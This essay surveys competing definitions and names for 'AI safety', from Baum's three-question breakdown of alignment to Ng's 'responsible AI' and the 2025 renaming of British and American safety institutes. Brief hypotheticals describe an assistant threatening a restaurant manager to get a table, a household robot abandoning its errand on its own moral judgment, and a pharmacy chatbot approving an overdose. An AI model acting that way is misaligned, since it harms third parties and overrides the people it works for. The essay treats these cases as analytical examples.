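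They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that research on social harms should appear at the same conferences as research on catastrophic harms.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that even a definition this broad does not include everything in AI ethics, because much of ethics is not about preventing harm. For example, a bank may owe a rejected applicant an explanation even if it prevents no future mistake. Research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation would also fall outside AI safety.

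People who fear extinction object instead that a broad field would neglect that risk. The reply is that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it isn't more effective, but their definition doesn't depend on their being right about this.

The fifth step is the weakest. It compares two communities that have a built-in bias with one that is simply described as ranking projects on their merits. A real funder who adopted the broad definition would still have to compare a measured fall in racist output with a small and disputed reduction in the chance of extinction, with no agreed scale for doing so. The funder might favour whichever harm was in the news. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that narrow definitions only hide the comparison. That is true,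 but specialists can often do useful work without settling it, just as cardiologists can treat heart disease without ranking it against other illnesses.

The word "aims" also allows safetywashing, because almost anyone who makes a model more accurate can say they aimed to prevent harmful mistakes. *What Is AI Safety?* similarly argues that the Catastrophic Conception would let a company talk about distant disasters while resisting rules on present ones.

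Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thinks "AI safety" doesn't need broadening because it was never a narrow term. She told Albergotti that academic researchers, and later trust and safety teams at technology companies, had always used a broad definition. In her view, the British government was trying to narrow it in 2023, when its new institute concentrated on technical problems with future advanced systems. She contrasted this with American policy, which addressed harms such as fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

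Albergotti writes that for most of the previous decade, a small group worried about catastrophes used the phrase "AI safety," while people who studied bias considered themselves a separate field. Some early uses do support Nelson, such as the "AI Safety Disclosure" that Schmaltz proposed in 2018 for NLP papers. But her claim is better supported for the research than for its name, because researchers had studied harmful algorithms for years, often under headings such as fairness and ethics.

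Each side also suspects the other's motives. Nelson said some people wanted to narrow the term. Yudkowsky told Albergotti he guessed that people who study AI bias were broadening the vocabulary to kill efforts to prevent extinction. Neither offered evidence of what those people intended.

### Naming the concern itself

Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, suggests avoiding the general term where a specific one will do. He told Albergotti in March 2024 that people worried about deepfakes or openly released models should name those concerns. He guessed that "safety" was near its peak and that people would soon choose other adjectives.

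Aguirre's advice is good for a sentence or a paper title, and it would have helped with much of the confusion in NLP. It is harder to follow when naming the whole area. A government can't list every harm in an institute's name, and a team set up to look for deepfakes might not notice that its chatbot encourages users' delusions. An organisation with a general name can still follow the advice by wording its reports precisely.

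Albergotti goes further and wants to divide the work as well as the vocabulary. He compares AI safety with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US agency that protects workers from physical harm. He doubts that any agency could do that job and also prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that arguments about the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures would damage support for safety work on biological weapons.

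Language models are harder to divide up than workplaces, however. Making a ladder safer does not affect who gets hired, but one round of fine-tuning can change a chatbot's answers about weapons, race and medicine at the same time, so separate teams would have to test each other's changes. Albergotti's worry about politics is more persuasive, as the later history of the British and American institutes suggests.

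The usual specific alternative for people who mean existential safety is "AGI safety". Its supporters like it because "AGI" refers to very powerful systems, which makes it harder to present a well-behaved customer service bot as progress on the problem. But people disagree about what AGI is, and a system might be dangerous without having the full range of human abilities. The label could also become less specific if companies start describing their ordinary products as AGI. It would then cover problems such as insults and bad medical advice, and people who mean existential safety would need another term.

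*What Is AI Safety?* rejects a separate discipline for existential risks from advanced AI, whatever people call it, because catastrophic and everyday harms have too much in common. This is a stronger argument against splitting the research than against the label, since a speciality within a broad field also needs a name.

"AGI safety" also leaves open what "safe" means. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res (2022), calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, a definition he takes from Yudkowsky. He did not recommend accepting those odds, but thought that a team able to build a useful AGI with that level of risk would have solved most of the problem and could then lower the risk much further. In safety science, by contrast, no industry would call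 such a risk acceptable.

Soares prefers the term "alignment" because a machine too weak to do anything is perfectly safe, and he wants one that does a great deal of good. A reader who replied to him objected to treating safety as a property of a single system. The reader described it as a continuing process with several layers, including monitoring and careful deployment, which is much closer to how engineers keep aircraft safe.

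### "Responsible AI"

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wants to replace "AI safety" with "responsible AI". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (February 2025), he compares "AI safety" with "laptop safety". People can use a laptop well or badly, but he does not consider the laptop itself safe or unsafe. He thinks the same is true of AI, so people should judge its applications. He also thinks "responsible AI" reminds people that avoiding harmful uses is their job.

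Ng himself mentions the best objection, which is that an aeroplane can be unsafe because of how it was built, even with a skilled and attentive pilot. Language models often resemble the aeroplane more than the laptop. If training has made a model agree too readily with its users, even a responsible business that builds a chatbot on it starts with that fault. Ng could reply that the application still determines the danger, since excessive agreement matters little in an app that suggests pet names but a great deal in a pharmacy. That is a reason to test applications as well as models, but it doesn't show that models have no safety properties of their own.

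The new name could also shift blame. A model's developer might call the pharmacy irresponsible, while the pharmacy, which cannot inspect the model's training, might say it relied on the developer. Ng's case is also partly political. He hopes that dropping "AI safety" will speed up AI's benefits, and he believes Britain's 2023 summit slowed European development without making anybody safer. He gives no figures for either effect.

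### Dividing alignment into parts

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, keeps the familiar words but asks researchers to say more when they use them. Baum, who works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, suggests answering three questions about any claim that a system is aligned:

- What is the aim? It might be safety, ethics, legality or doing what the user intends.
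- Does the claim concern the outcome or the way in which the system achieved it?
- Is the standard an individual's or a group's?

In one example, Peter asks an AI assistant to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. The assistant gets the table, possibly by threatening the shift manager. Peter intended to get the table, so the assistant is aligned with him on the outcome, but the threat would break society's moral rules. If Peter approves of the threat, the assistant is aligned with him on both the outcome and the method, but is still misaligned with society.

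Once somebody has chosen an aim and a standard for it, Baum makes alignment a matter of degree:

degree of alignment = f(p).

Here p is the share of the system's behaviour, in the relevant situations, that meets the standard, and f is any function that rises as p rises. A chatbot that meets its standard in 990 of 1,000 conversations has p = 0.99. Measuring alignment this way makes claims easier to compare, but it ignores how serious each failure is. Suppose the standard for a pharmacy's chatbot includes "never approve an overdose" and "say whether to take the tablets with food". A chatbot that breaks the first rule in ten of 1,000 conversations gets the same 0.99 as one that breaks the second rule in ten. Baum lets the required level of alignment depend on the context, so a developer could demand a much higher p for overdoses, but only after separating the two rules.

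Baum also argues that safety and ethics should be kept separate. He defines a system's safety as its robustness against harmful malfunctions in foreseeable and intended uses, when nobody is attacking it. Harm can include discrimination as well as injury. He imagines terrorists with an AI system designed to attack power stations and other infrastructure. If the system never malfunctions, it may be perfectly safe by his definition, although it is clearly unethical.

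Most readers would find "perfectly safe" a bizarre description of that system. Baum accepts the result because he wants one word for whether a system works as intended and another for whether anyone should use it. He also gives a reason to keep ethics separate from users' intentions. In another story, philosophers discover the correct moral theory and engineers build it into household robots. A family sends its robot to do the shopping, but the robot leaves to help build wells for people in greater need and never returns.

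The distinctions are most useful in the body of a paper. The three questions have 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible combinations of answers, given the four aims listed above, and specifying a moral theory or legal code adds more. Few people will put all that in a title, so anyone who reads only titles will still see just "alignment".

### The pharmacy chatbot again

These writers' proposals would classify the pharmacy chatbot's mistakes differently, though none of the writers discussed the chatbot itself. The table also includes a milder failure, in which the chatbot mocks a customer's weight.

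| Proposal | It approves a double dose | It mocks a customer's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Use "safety" as safety science does | A safety problem | Not a safety problem unless it causes severe psychological injury |
| Keep "AI safety" broad | An AI safety problem | An AI safety problem |
| Name the concern | "Dangerous dosage advice" | "Insults" |
| Use "AGI safety" | Outside the field unless the model counts as AGI | Outside the field unless the model counts as AGI |
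| Use "responsible AI" | An unsafe application | A harmful application |
| Divide alignment into parts | A failure of safety | A failure to follow social norms, and of safety if it does harm |
| Keep existing names | Whatever the researcher's field already calls it | Whatever the researcher's field already calls it |

The overdose is a safety problem under most of the definitions, so changing the label would do little for that customer. The insult could easily go untested. If the pharmacy's safety staff use the engineers' meaning, they may leave rudeness to customer service, which may assume that the safety staff have tested for it.

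### What a new name costs

The last row of the table reflects a point from Paul Christiano, who uses "alignment" to mean that a system tries to do what its user wants. He called his subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "AI alignment" after some people objected to the old name and a colleague from MIRI suggested the new one. He later thought he had misunderstood the suggestion. MIRI was already associated with Yudkowsky's broader definition, so the change left two groups using one word for different problems.

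A critic then asked Christiano to leave "alignment" for the broad problem and call his narrower one "AI motivation". Christiano declined, saying that people had introduced many terms and changed them often. He said he had already revised the language on his blog several times at other people's request, and each change had made things more confusing. He proposed that when people split a term in two, the already more common meaning should keep the old word.

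Christiano's rule would limit the disruption, but applying it requires knowing which meaning is more common, and that may vary between communities. Most papers that effective altruists read may use "alignment" in his sense, while most NLP papers do not. Christiano and his critic both said they would accept "beneficial AI" for the broad problem and "alignment" for the narrow one if everyone else did, but neither could get everyone else to agree.

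Old papers would keep their titles, so even if all NLP researchers adopted a new name next year, a student would have to search for that name as well as "AI safety", "dialogue safety" and the other existing terms. A new name is most useful for work that has no established name, or whose current name causes enough confusion to justify another search term. It would be reasonable to define "safety" in a paper's first paragraph before trying to replace the term.

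### Two governments drop "safety"

Two governments renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. On 14 February, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would have a new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer links with defence and national security bodies.

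Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he explained that the new name better fitted the priorities the team had always had. Other parts of his department dealt with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also said that the institute would help to address dangers that might come from AI models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. "Security" in the institute's name is therefore broader than the NLP meaning, which requires an attacker.

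Earlier descriptions of the institute don't fit well with Kyle's account. Fearnley and Habli quote one that lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the properties relevant to safety. The Independent reports that when Rishi Sunak set up the institute as prime minister in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* he was "deeply concerned".

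But Nelson had complained a year earlier that the institute was too narrow, which supports Kyle. Neither government statement gives staff numbers or spending on bias before and after the change, so it is unclear how much work stopped. The institute still had its new name in November 2026, when its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

The American change was more explicitly political. On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Albergotti had reported in 2024 that the institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills.

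The new centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, it would test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and help companies develop voluntary standards. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and oppose other governments' burdensome regulation of American technology. Its tasks do not include privacy or workforce skills.

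Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a sign of a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation and competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission. The task list partly supports both views, because the government kept the testing of dangerous capabilities but put it alongside promoting American companies and removed several social harms from the agency's stated work.

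By October 2026 the agency had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior agency officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff were informally reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about the agency's independence. A reader might infer from the three names that the agency's priorities had moved from safety to innovation and then to superintelligence, but not that its staff were reportedly answering to the White House.
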